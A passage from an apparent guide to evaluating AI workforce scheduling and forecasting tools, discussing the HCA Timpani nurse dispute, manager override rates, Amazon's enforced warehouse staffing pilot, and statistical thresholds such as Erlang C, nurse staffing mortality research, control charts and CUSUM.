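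People also adapt to what their managers measure. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports a poll of 202 American nurses by Black Book Research, a market research company, in August 2026. Just over half said they had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid being flagged by software, and 59% said that individual metrics did not show teamwork. A commercial poll this small is only rough evidence, but call centre nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente made a similar complaint in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). They said that monitoring tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. Shorter calls make a queue move faster, but if advisers are cutting people off, the harm will show up weeks later as complaints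 or repeat calls.

So the advice line needs to check its proxies. Every quarter it could ask whether the teams with the most late changes also had the most sickness, or whether the weeks with short waits had more repeat calls. It should expect unclear answers for some time. If a fifth of the 300 staff leave in a normal year, about 15 leave each quarter, and chance would often push that to 19 or 20, so only a large rise in one quarter's resignations would be good evidence of a problem. If a year of data shows no connection between a proxy and the outcome it stands for, the deployer should replace the proxy.

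### The dispute over Timpani

HCA, the largest hospital chain in the United States, has argued with its nurses for much of 2026 about whether its scheduling software, Timpani, works. Timpani forecasts staffing needs about 30 days ahead and builds schedules from the forecasts and nurses' preferences. HCA developed it with the data company Palantir, launched it at nine sites in 2023 and now uses it in more than 130 hospitals.

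HCA Healthcare's case for Timpani rests largely on time saved and preferences met. *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in the company's own magazine, reports that the tool had saved nursing leaders "hundreds of hours" and met 98% of requests for days off. It doesn't compare either figure with the earlier process. Hundreds of hours is also not much across many hospitals over two years, and time saved does not measure the quality of the schedules. An HCA executive has since written that the tool reduced the use of contract nurses and increased retention, which would be stronger evidence if other causes could be ruled out.

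Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the magazine *Wired*. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, told the magazine that she requested 50 particular shifts over four months, and that more than half the time the scheduling software, Timpani, gave her others. Lee Barker, a nurse in Missouri, said that less than a year after Timpani arrived, essentially every nurse at the facility had been scheduled on a day they had asked to have off. Both are leaders in the union National Nurses United.

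Some of this is compatible with HCA's figures. The tool could grant 98% of requests for days off and fewer than half of requests for particular shifts. HCA told *Wired* that it schedules nurses on 1% of the days they ask to have off. If each nurse asks for 50 days off a year and the refusals are random, about 40% of nurses would still be scheduled on at least one of them. For Barker's account to be right, the refusal rate would have to be higher, or nurses would have to make many more requests. Either is possible at one facility, and a company-wide average would not show it.

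Retzloff, who has a decade of experience, also described recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide them. HCA's executive wrote that over 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". Depending on how HCA defines a mix, a shift with one veteran and four juniors might count as one.

Wells and Park (2026) argue in *AI Comes for Nursing* that asking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks is too narrow a test. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published the study in November. The Mexican newspaper El Financiero reports that they held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states, and a workshop with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Nurses described being scheduled for six shifts in a row and, in one case, an intensive care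 shift dangerously short of staff. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool, and that its staff get 98% of their shift preferences over millions of shifts a year.

HCA is right that 16 volunteers can't show how common a problem is, and Wells and Park say so too. Focus groups are good for finding out what can go wrong, and therefore what to count. For example, HCA can check its records for runs of six shifts in a row. HCA's reply also used its 98% figure too broadly, since the 2025 article applied it only to days off.

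WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that the union also surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani, and that the results showed the tool made understaffed shifts and a poor mix of skills more likely. The report gives no percentages and doesn't explain how the union chose the nurses. Without figures from before the launch, a survey taken afterward can record what nurses believe has changed, but it can't measure the change.

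On 2 December nurses from several states protested at Palantir's office in Tampa. One of them, Amanda Hollingshead, who works in an emergency department in Florida, said that Timpani had cut the number of staff at the start of the day and created partial shifts for agency nurses, which left gaps at busy times and made patients wait longer. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths, but neither statement answers a complaint about rosters. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* notes that the union was starting contract negotiations at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents nurses. The negotiations gave the union a reason to press its complaints, and HCA has a commercial interest, so there is equally good reason to check both sides' accounts against records.

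Most of these disagreements concern things that somebody could have counted.

| Disputed point | Metric to agree before launch |
|---|---|
| Shifts are understaffed | Uncovered nursing hours in each unit, measured against the patients who were actually there |
| Teams lack experience | Share of shifts below a minimum number of nurses with, say, two years' experience |
| The tool ignores requests | Refused days off and refused shifts, counted separately for each hospital |
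| Nurses work too many days running | Longest run of shifts for each nurse each month |
| The tool saves time | Managers' hours spent on schedules, plus nurses' hours spent on swaps and appeals |

The last row matters because managers may save time partly because work has shifted to nurses. Nurses told *Wired* that they now spend more time trying to trade shifts or appeal against schedules.

HCA was also unusually well placed to make the comparison. It introduced Timpani hospital by hospital over three years, so it could have compared hospitals that had the tool with similar ones still waiting for it. Its chief clinical officer, Michael Cuffe, describes roughly this approach to new ideas in general. Justice quotes him in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* as saying that HCA pilots a solution in one division and rolls it out once it sees the desired effect on patient care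 with "absolute statistical certainty". The article also describes Timpani but gives no such result for it. If HCA has one, publishing it would support the company's case better than another figure about days off.

Uncovered hours depend on how many nurses a unit is supposed to have, and the union's main accusation is that HCA wants that number to be lower. If the company lowers it, uncovered hours fall while the ward gets busier. The two sides would have to agree on a staffing standard before counting these hours could help settle the dispute, and they might never do so. Harm to patients would be even harder to trace to a schedule, because many other things affect it.

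Measuring a tool's performance also requires keeping its records. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about its scheduling tool, Timpani. She says HCA routinely deleted the data Timpani used to build schedules, so no one could audit how well it worked. By October HCA had not formally responded in court, and her claims are untested. A deployer can avoid a similar dispute simply by storing each forecast, the requests entered into the tool and the first version of each schedule, before anyone edits it.

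## What it means when managers override the tool

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that people change or reject. Deployers can collect it easily because the software can log each change a manager makes to a shift. It is an imperfect measure of the tool's quality, even though it comes from the people who know the work best, because managers also override good tools and sometimes approve bad schedules without reading them.

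The override rate depends on what counts as one recommendation. Each of the advice line's ten teams works about 300 shifts a fortnight. If every team manager changes three of them, the rate is 100% when counted by schedule and 1% when counted by shift. An average can also hide large differences between teams. A rate of 8% across the whole line could mean that nine teams change 2% of their shifts and the tenth changes 62%.

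### Why managers override a lot

If managers change a fifth of all shifts, the tool may be wrong, or it may lack information they have. For example, a manager may know that a customer mailing goes out on Thursday, or that everyone on Monday's late shift is new. Research on stock control suggests that managers can be good at spotting such cases. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study in which managers had 5.71% higher odds of overriding a model when demand for a part was volatile. Their changes improved stocking decisions in those cases, even though the managers had no explicit sign of how well the model was doing.

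Managers may also distrust a good tool. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to poor performance from an AI forecast than from a traditional one, partly because they expect more of AI. They also adjust forecasts less as the algorithm improves. One bad Monday forecast could therefore raise the advice line's override rate for weeks, though the rate should fall again if later forecasts are good.

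Sometimes a manager trusts the tool but overrides it because they have a different goal. The scheduling tool selects the cheapest shifts that meet the target for the whole line, while a manager responsible for one team has reason to keep a spare person on it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises field data from a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when past data were limited or conditions uncertain. Their changes could do harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. But a manager with a different goal may be right, for example in moving a shift so that an adviser can collect her child, even if the new schedule costs slightly more.

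The override rate also counts every change equally. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models caseworkers who can depart from an algorithm's housing recommendations only a limited number of times. It considers the case where most overrides bring modest gains and a few bring very large ones, such as averting an imminent safety crisis. If staffing overrides follow a similar pattern, 95 of the advice line's overrides might be trivial while five prevent serious disruption on a Monday. Managers told to override less could end up not making some of those five.

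### When almost nobody overrides

An override rate near zero can mean that the tool is right, that managers have stopped checking it, or that they fear punishment for overriding it. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI makes people more likely to stop checking, because they have more reason to delegate and may start following recommendations without thinking.

The advice line can look for signs that managers are approving drafts without reading them, such as a manager approving 300 shifts in ten seconds. It could also occasionally put a faulty draft in managers' approval queues, such as one that leaves a Monday three people short, and withdraw it before publication. It would tell managers in advance that it does this. If they approve four out of five faulty drafts, their low override rate is not evidence that the tool is good.

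Some overrides never reach the log. If the software blocks a change, a manager can phone an adviser and ask her to come in anyway.

### Amazon's warehouse staffing software

Amazon's pilot of automated staffing in its warehouses raised most of these possibilities at once. Business Insider described the pilot in two reports, in June and July 2026, based on internal documents and Slack messages. Other outlets summarised both.

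IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the July report, names three systems. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in. The load-balancing system recalculates about every three minutes using package volumes, forecasts and other operational data, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. It is meant to reduce the time workers spend at stations that temporarily have no work.

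Amazon's documents projected that load balancing could save nearly 7 million hours of work and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure may be little more than the hours multiplied by the cost of labour. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity. If so, they aren't evidence of whether the managers or the software made better decisions.

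Managers complained on Slack that the software overreacted to brief dips in volume, took workers away from urgent areas and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. Workers sometimes couldn't take new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager said automatic moves had left packages circling the warehouse instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system turned off until Amazon fixed it.

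In El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, another manager complained, asking whether the software understood that a man of 1.9 metres and 113 kilos was much better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45 kilos. This may be useful local knowledge, but an older woman could also lose work because of such a guess about her age and size. An employer should want that reason on record before deciding that the manager knew better.

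Some managers wanted to keep more people in their areas to protect productivity, or because they thought the work needed more people than the software recommended. Those motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Amazon also acknowledged internally that some warehouses overstaffed, hid hours by editing time records and used loopholes to get around the rules.

Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately, citing no metric and promising to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that Amazon would turn enforcement off for now, which in effect made the tool advisory. Other managers wanted the heads of their warehouses to be able to turn enforcement off themselves.

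Amazon concluded from the overrides that it needed more enforcement. It wrote in an internal document that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models unless the system enforced limits. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) says the goal for 2026 is "hard enforcement". The Greek business site Newmoney reports that Amazon planned to track every deviation from the recommendations. Amazon's targets for the year also included fewer manual staffing changes.

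That target is a poor measure of success for an enforced tool, because the recorded override rate will fall once the software blocks overrides, whether or not staffing improves. Managers may instead make some of their changes in the time records, where they had already hidden hours.

Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of the July report was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology in a small number of American warehouses to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack channel contained only a few managers, whose comments didn't reflect the current system.

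All of this can be true of a small pilot whose goal is hard enforcement. Dagens PS reports a plan to introduce load balancing at all of Amazon's robotic distribution centres in North America during the year, although Amazon has said its wider plans may change. The Slack messages show that during at least one test, a manager who disagreed with the software had to ask someone else to switch enforcement off, but they don't show how common the complaints were.

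### Whether accuracy needs enforcement

According to Newmoney and El HuffPost, Amazon also wrote that it could not meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. If this were right, a deployer would have to stop its managers from overriding the tool before it knew whether the tool was accurate enough to justify doing so.

For a forecast, the claim is mostly wrong, since planners can score even a forecast made in shadow mode against the calls or packages that arrive. (Inside a warehouse there are exceptions, because the number of packages that reach the packers depends on how many people are working earlier in the process.)

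Amazon's argument was reasonable for recommendations about where people should work. Suppose the advice line's tool recommends staffing for 1,000 half-hours, and managers follow 800 recommendations and override 200. The table shows the share of calls answered within 20 seconds.

| | With the tool's staffing | With the manager's staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 800 half-hours, followed | 82% | Unknown |
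| 200 half-hours, overridden | Unknown | 74% |

Managers may have stepped in because they expected trouble, so the gap between 82% and 74% doesn't show that overrides do harm. The overrides helped a lot if the tool's staffing would have achieved 60% in those 200 half-hours, and did harm if it would have achieved 80%, but the line's records would be identical in both cases. If all half-hours are equally busy, the overall result is 80.4%, and full enforcement would have produced 77.6% in the first case or 81.6% in the second.

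If the advice line enforced every recommendation, it would learn how the tool performs in difficult half-hours, which would fill in the bottom left cell. But it would have no record of how managers would have handled them, so the cell beside it would be empty. Partial enforcement can also mislead. If managers get enforcement switched off whenever a warehouse is in trouble, the enforced hours will be the easy ones. A fair comparison needs some cases that follow the tool's plan and some that follow the manager's, with the plan for each case chosen regardless of how difficult it is.

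### How to compare the two plans

The easiest way to judge an override is to save the tool's plan beside the manager's and score both once the calls have come in. Suppose the tool recommends 25 people for a half-hour and the manager raises this to 28 because of a mailing. If 112 calls arrive, the queueing formula gives 57% answered in time with 25 people and 86% with 28, so the override was right. If only 100 arrive, 25 people would have answered 84% in time, and the other three could have been in training. One result could be luck, but fifty from the same manager would help show whether that manager's overrides improve on the tool's plans.

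This method works for numbers of people, but it can't score a decision to replace a junior adviser with an experienced one, or a charge nurse's decision to move a patient. Scoring forecasts alone is also limited. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, supported the view that better forecasts don't necessarily lead to higher profits. At the advice line, an error of 12 calls does more harm on a Monday when staffing is tight than on a day with staff to spare.

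When the missing result can't be calculated, the deployer can randomise. A manager who proposes a low-risk change to a draft schedule records it with her reason, and a computerised coin toss decides whether it takes effect. The cases where the change takes effect and those where it doesn't are then equally difficult on average, because a manager wanted to override the tool in all of them. The toss has to happen before the schedule is published so that the experiment doesn't cause late changes for staff. Changes that concern safety, illness, rest rules or a promise to an adviser should not be randomised.

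The comparison needs a fair amount of data. If the share of calls answered in time typically varies by 20 points between half-hours, 200 randomised overrides would usually be enough to detect an effect of eight points, but probably not one of three. In practice the line would need more data than this, because neighbouring half-hours share staff and queues. Managers might also propose extra changes in the hope that half get through.

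A large employer can avoid some of these problems by randomising whole sites. Amazon planned to use its systems at dozens of centres, so it could randomly choose which centres enforce the recommendations first and compare them with centres where managers keep the final say. This would fit easily into a staged release. The advice line's ten teams are too few for a simple version of this test, but they could switch between the two arrangements every few weeks.

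### Two studies of managers' discretion

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool's stock decisions. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability. The merchants did better than the tool for products in their growth stage and worse for mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that newer products have less sales history for a tool to use.

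Stock decisions are an imperfect guide to staffing because advisers care which days they work. Some staffing overrides are worth making for the adviser's sake, even though a study of profits would count them only as a cost. The closest equivalent to a growing product at the advice line might be a new phone service with little call history. Managers' changes to the forecast there may deserve more trust than their changes to an ordinary Tuesday.

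*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies retail stores where managers could override an AI tool that forecast demand and scheduled staff. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes the work as examining how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool. The average override may not raise productivity, even though some do.

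C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, a consultancy's account of a webinar that discussed Kwon's research, reports that managers adjusted schedules 66% of the time. This figure is second-hand, and it may count a schedule with one changed shift as an override. Even so, if managers override that often and some of their changes raise productivity, a high override rate alone is a weak argument for making managers follow the tool's schedules.

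### A band with two limits

The advice line could use the override rate as an alert, with illustrative values like these.

| Part | The advice line's rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of shifts in the draft schedule that managers change |
| Band | 3% to 15%, for the whole line and for each team |
| Window and minimum data | 28 days, with at least 400 shifts |
| Above the band | Sort overrides by reason and score both plans against actual calls |
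| Below the band | Check approval times, look for changes outside the software and test managers with faulty drafts |
| Person responsible | An analyst from outside the project, within five working days; the tool keeps running |

No single override rate suits every employer, so the line should base its acceptable range on its first months in advisory mode. It needs figures for each team because managers differ. The warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) believed that managers could amplify or soften an algorithm's influence on them, depending on whether those managers looked into the circumstances behind its data. Advisers' jobs may also differ greatly depending on whether their manager ever overrides the tool.

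For each override, the manager should choose a reason code and add a short explanation. The codes could cover incorrect data, an event the tool didn't know about, skills or experience, a safety or rest problem, an adviser's own needs, and the manager's preference. Few managers will choose preference, so the analyst has to check a sample of the overrides. For example, if a manager added people for an expected surge, the analyst can use the call records to see whether it came.

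Managers' reasons for overriding the tool can also help improve it. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* combined a laboratory experiment with a field study and found that training a model on human judgement gave more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust its output. The advice line could start more simply, by giving the tool the mailing calendar if managers keep adding staff for customer mailings. *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System*, advice from the provider Fourth, similarly treats manual edits as signs of where a system falls short, but it also suggests making it a goal to reduce them. A deployer that adopts this goal before finding out why managers make the edits may lose that information.

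The override rate should not halt the tool automatically. If a rate of 15% triggered a halt, managers who disliked the tool could stop it by changing enough shifts. If a very low rate triggered one, the tool could be halted because its plans were so good that nobody needed to correct them. The analyst's investigation can still lead to a halt. If managers' plans consistently beat the tool's, its forecast error or uncovered hours should already have exceeded their own limits. If neither has, those limits are probably too loose.

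## Setting the thresholds

A threshold can permit more harm than anyone meant to accept, or be so tight that ordinary variation keeps triggering it. The decision about how much harm to accept should come before the statistical check for false alarms. The advice line's managers first decide the worst result that callers or staff should have to put up with, and the planners work out how large an error in the tool would cause it. The planners then check how often chance would produce an error of that size.

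Software can do little of the work of setting thresholds. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the work of configuring monitors. They point out that whether a statistically detectable change matters depends on the business that uses the tool's output.

### From a waiting time to a forecast error

Suppose the head of operations decides that callers should never face an average wait of more than 60 seconds. To turn this into a limit on the forecast, the planners need the Erlang C formula in full. With N people on the phones, a load of R and an average call length of S, the probability that a caller has to wait is

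C = X / (X + Y)

X = (R^N / N!) × N / (N − R)

Y = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1) / (N − 1)!

and the average wait is C × S / (N − R). The table applies this to 25 people and six-minute calls.

| Calls per half-hour | Load | Callers who have to wait | Answered within 20 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the forecast) | 20 | 21% | 84% | 15 seconds |
| 105 | 21 | 31% | 75% | 28 seconds |
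| 110 | 22 | 43% | 63% | 52 seconds |
| 115 | 23 | 59% | 47% | 106 seconds |
| 120 | 24 | 78% | 26% | 280 seconds |

Every five extra calls use up one of the five spare advisers, so the wait roughly doubles at first and then rises faster. At 125 calls there are no spare advisers, and the queue grows for as long as the calls keep coming.

The average wait reaches 60 seconds at about 111 calls, so the limit allows 11% more calls than forecast. The same gap is an under-forecast of 10% if the planners divide by the calls received, as in the formula for bias. They should write down which figure they mean.

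By this calculation, the 10% limit in the advice line's stop condition is about right but leaves almost no margin. If half the days bring 105 calls per half-hour and the other half bring 115, the total is 10% above forecast, the same as with a steady 110. But the average caller waits 69 seconds instead of 52, because the busier days add more to the wait than the quieter days take away. A limit of 7% or 8% on the total would leave some room for this variation.

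The same percentage error in the forecast also affects waits differently at different hours. In a quiet half-hour with 20 expected calls and seven people to answer them, the average wait reaches 60 seconds only when calls run about 25% over the forecast. A single limit for the whole day is either too loose for the busy hours or too strict for the quiet ones.

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady rate, that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, that all advisers work at the same speed and take calls from one queue, and that no caller hangs up while waiting. It also gives long-run averages. At 120 calls, the queue would take hours to build up to a wait of 280 seconds, so a single bad half-hour lengthens waits less than the table suggests. *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, by Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, compares the formula with a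 simulation that relaxes many of these assumptions and reports significant errors. Erlang A, a related formula, allows for callers who give up, but its results are harder to calculate, according to *Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling*, by the same three researchers.

The advice line can check the conversion against its own records. Planners can plot the average wait in each past half-hour against the number of calls per adviser to see where the wait passes 60 seconds. If that happens at, say, 114 calls rather than the formula's 111, they should use their own figure.

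The advice line needs a limit on waiting time, so that someone acts to protect callers whatever the cause, and a separate limit on forecast error, to decide whether to withdraw the tool's powers. A wait of more than 60 seconds is not enough reason to halt the forecasting tool, because long waits can also result from sickness, a slow computer system or a supervisor calling everyone into a meeting.

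### Absolute and relative limits

Legal rest periods and limits on waiting are absolute, meaning that they don't depend on how well the earlier process worked. If the law requires 11 hours between shifts and the tool rosters someone with nine, it is no defence that the earlier spreadsheet did the same.

Minimum staffing levels are another example. *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) studied nine Japanese hospitals in a payment tier that requires one nurse for every seven patients, or about 3.4 hours of nursing per patient per day. A scheduling tool that plans below such a minimum has failed, even if its schedules are cheap or popular.

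An absolute limit is a poor test of a tool if the employer was already breaching it. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, counted a patient as safely covered when the nurses available made up more than 90% of those needed. Average coverage was 65.5%. A stop condition at 90% would have halted any scheduling tool there on its first day, although planners working by hand would have faced the same shortage. To judge the tool, a hospital needs to compare its schedules with those that people produced from the same number of staff. The 90% figure is still needed to show that the hospital has too few nurses.

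A limit relative to the baseline compares the tool with the method already in use. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, describes a widely used sepsis warning model whose provider reported an accuracy score of about 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 on their own patients, no better than a simpler severity score already in use. Hundreds of health systems had adopted the model by the time the researchers published their results. Requiring the model to beat the simpler score on local patients would have exposed the problem before launch.

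For the advice line, a relative limit might be that the tool's error over a month is no more than two percentage points above the spreadsheet's. The planners can keep producing the spreadsheet forecast in the background, so that both methods are compared over the same public holidays and mailings. They should also fix the baseline at launch. If they recalculated it each quarter from the latest data, a tool that got slightly worse every quarter would never breach its limit.

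### Nurse staffing and deaths

Few employers know how much harm a given staffing shortfall does. Hospitals know more than most, because researchers have linked daily nurse rosters to patients' deaths.

Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, followed 138,133 patients on 32 wards of a hospital in the south of England. They compared each day's nursing hours per patient with the ward's own average, so that busy wards weren't measured against quiet ones. A patient's risk of death was 3% higher for each day in the first five of their stay when the ward had fewer registered nurse hours than its average. It was 5% higher on days when admissions per nurse exceeded 125% of the ward's average.

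*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample of 626,313 admissions to 185 wards in four English hospital groups. It found a 7.9% higher risk of death for each day below the ward average. In its model, three such days correspond to a risk about 26% higher. The 2018 study adjusted for patients' vital signs on arrival, while the main 2024 model relied on age, diagnosis, other illnesses and type of admission, which may explain part of the difference between 3% and 7.9%.

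None of these studies could randomly assign patients to short-staffed wards, so some of the association may have other causes. For instance, a sudden run of very ill patients could both stretch the nurses and raise the number of deaths. The 2018 study checked whether staffing was lower when patients were at higher risk and found no significant link. The Catalan study reported a much larger difference, a 59% lower risk of death among safely covered patients, but it compared patients at one point in time, which makes it harder to separate the effect of staffing from other differences between wards.

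The research hasn't established a nurse staffing level above which harm stops. In a 2024 study, Griffiths and colleagues got similar results when they moved the cut-off for low staffing below the ward average, and a larger estimated effect when they moved it above. The ward average would go off too often as a trigger for a single day, since 45% of patient days fell below it. A hospital could instead track how many patient days fall below each ward's average from before the tool's launch.

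Suppose that share rises from 45% to 50% after the launch. Patients in the 2024 study spent about four of their first five days on the wards, so each would have an extra 0.2 days of low staffing. If the association is causal, this would raise their risk of death by about 1.5%. With 5.1% of patients dying within 30 days, that is roughly eight more deaths per 10,000 admissions.

A hospital could not detect those eight deaths in its death count, because it would expect about 510 deaths among 10,000 admissions, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 22. A change in the share of low-staffed days is much easier to detect. In a hospital with 30 wards, chance would typically move the four-week share by about 1.7 percentage points if the days were independent, so a rise of five points would stand out. The threshold therefore has to be on staffing, even though its purpose is to prevent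 deaths.

The timing of nurse staffing may matter as well as the daily total. Morioka and colleagues matched patients who had experienced below-normal staffing with similar patients who hadn't. When the day shift was short, 3.2% died in hospital, against 2.8% of the matched patients. For evening and night shifts, the figures were 3.1% against 3.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A tool that moved nurses from days to nights could therefore make wards more dangerous without changing the 24-hour total, which is a reason for hospitals to set separate limits for each shift.

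### Weighing too few against too many

If the call forecast for the advice line is off by 10% in either direction, staffing is off by about two people. The line has 25 people for a forecast of 100 calls, but it needs 27 if 110 come and 23 if 90 come. The effect on waiting is less even, because 10 extra calls add 37 seconds to the average wait, while 10 fewer cut it by only 11 seconds.

A limit based on harm can give understaffing and overstaffing different weights. Suppose that over a fortnight the spreadsheet left the line short by 40 staff hours and overstaffed by 100, while the tool left it short by 70 and overstaffed by 40. If all hours count equally, the tool is better, with 110 misplaced hours against 140. If an hour short does three times as much harm as an hour over, the tool is worse, with a score of 250 against 220. The two score the same at a weight of two, and the tool is worse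 at any higher weight.

The weight also determines how many people to plan for. If a shortage costs c times as much as a surplus of the same size, the cheapest plan has enough people in c / (c + 1) of periods. With a weight of three, that is 75% of periods. A schedule built on the average forecast has enough people in about half of periods, which makes sense only if a shortage costs no more than a surplus.

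Saville, Monks and colleagues (2020) simulated this choice in *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*, using a year of data from 81 wards in English hospitals. The simulated hospitals could move nurses between wards and hire a limited number of temporary staff. Each row of the table gives the share of patient shifts (one patient on one shift) in which nursing hours were more than 15% below or above what patients needed.

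| Permanent staffing | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% of average demand | 65% | Under 1% |
| Average demand | 32% | 4% |
| Enough for demand on 90% of days | 21% | Just under 10% |

Planning for the average made shortages eight times as common as surpluses, partly because of absences and the lower productivity of temporary and redeployed staff in the simulation. A tool that produced this result would still look neutral if it were judged on its average error.

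Hospitals can express the weights in money. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used data from the 2024 mortality study to estimate the cost of bringing every short-staffed day up to the ward's average. Doing so would have cost £197 per admission and prevented 6,527 of 31,885 deaths. Each year of healthy life gained would have cost £2,778, well below the £10,000 that the English authorities treat as exceptional value. These estimates assume that low staffing caused the extra deaths.

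Filling the gaps with agency staff would have saved 62% fewer lives than filling them with permanent staff. A hospital that counts an agency nurse as full cover will therefore understate the harm from a tool that plans too few permanent nurses. It should report agency hours separately.

The advice line has no comparable research to draw on, so it will have to choose its weights by judgement. It should ask staff as well as managers, because advisers on flexible hours can lose some of their pay when there is a surplus.

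### Control charts

Once the planners know which error matters, they need a way to distinguish it from chance variation, and the simplest is a control chart. They first collect the tool's daily errors from a period when it was working normally, perhaps 60 days in shadow mode, and calculate the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors usually spread. Then they draw one line three standard deviations above the average and another three below, and investigate any day that falls outside the lines.

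Suppose a tool forecasts 2,000 calls a day, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 80 calls. Random variation in call arrivals alone would give a standard deviation of about 45, and the rest of the variation comes from weather, mailings and whatever else the forecast misses. The lines, at three standard deviations, are 240 calls above and below the forecast. If the errors are normally distributed and the tool is working properly, the number of calls will cross one of the lines on 0.27% of days, causing a false alarm about once every 370 days.

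The chart reacts quickly to large failures and slowly to small ones. If calls start to average 80 a day above forecast, a shift of one standard deviation, the error has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a line on any given day. The planners would wait 44 days on average for an alarm.

These figures are sensitive to the standard deviation. If the true value is 100 calls but the planners use 80 because the shadow period was unusually calm, false alarms come every 61 days instead of every 370. The planners should also chart forecast errors rather than calls, since calls rise and fall with the day of the week even when the forecast is perfect.

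### The cumulative sum

The control chart is slow to catch small shifts because it forgets each day as soon as the next begins. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, remembers. It keeps a running total of how far calls exceed the forecast, minus a daily allowance:

new total = previous total + calls above forecast − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later failure. A second total, calculated the same way, tracks forecasts that are too high. In the standard version, the allowance is half a standard deviation (40 calls here), and an alarm is triggered when either total exceeds five standard deviations (400 calls here).

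| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls above forecast | 90 | 20 | 150 | 60 | 130 | −10 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 110 |
| Running total | 50 | 30 | 140 | 160 | 250 | 200 | 280 | 340 | 370 | 440 |

None of these daily values is near the control chart's line at 240, but the CUSUM triggers an alarm on day 10. The next table gives the average number of daily observations before an alarm.

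| Lasting shift in the error | Three-sigma control chart | Standard CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a small lasting shift over four times as fast as the control chart and still raises fewer false alarms. The control chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, and it also catches recurring one-day errors that the CUSUM misses. In the earlier example, calls exceeded the forecast by 240 every Monday and fell 40 short on each of the other six days. Each week, the CUSUM would climb to about 200 on Monday and return to zero by Thursday. The control chart would probably raise an alarm within the first few Mondays, since each Monday has an even chance of crossing the line. Running both takes little extra effort.

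A shift of 80 calls is 4% of the forecast and would bring the average wait to around 25 seconds. Nobody at the advice line considers that intolerable, so the standard CUSUM should trigger an alert rather than a halt. For a stop condition, the planners can set the allowance midway between an error they accept and one they don't. If they accept 5% (100 calls a day) and reject 11% (220 calls a day, when the average wait reaches 60 seconds), the allowance is 160 calls a day.

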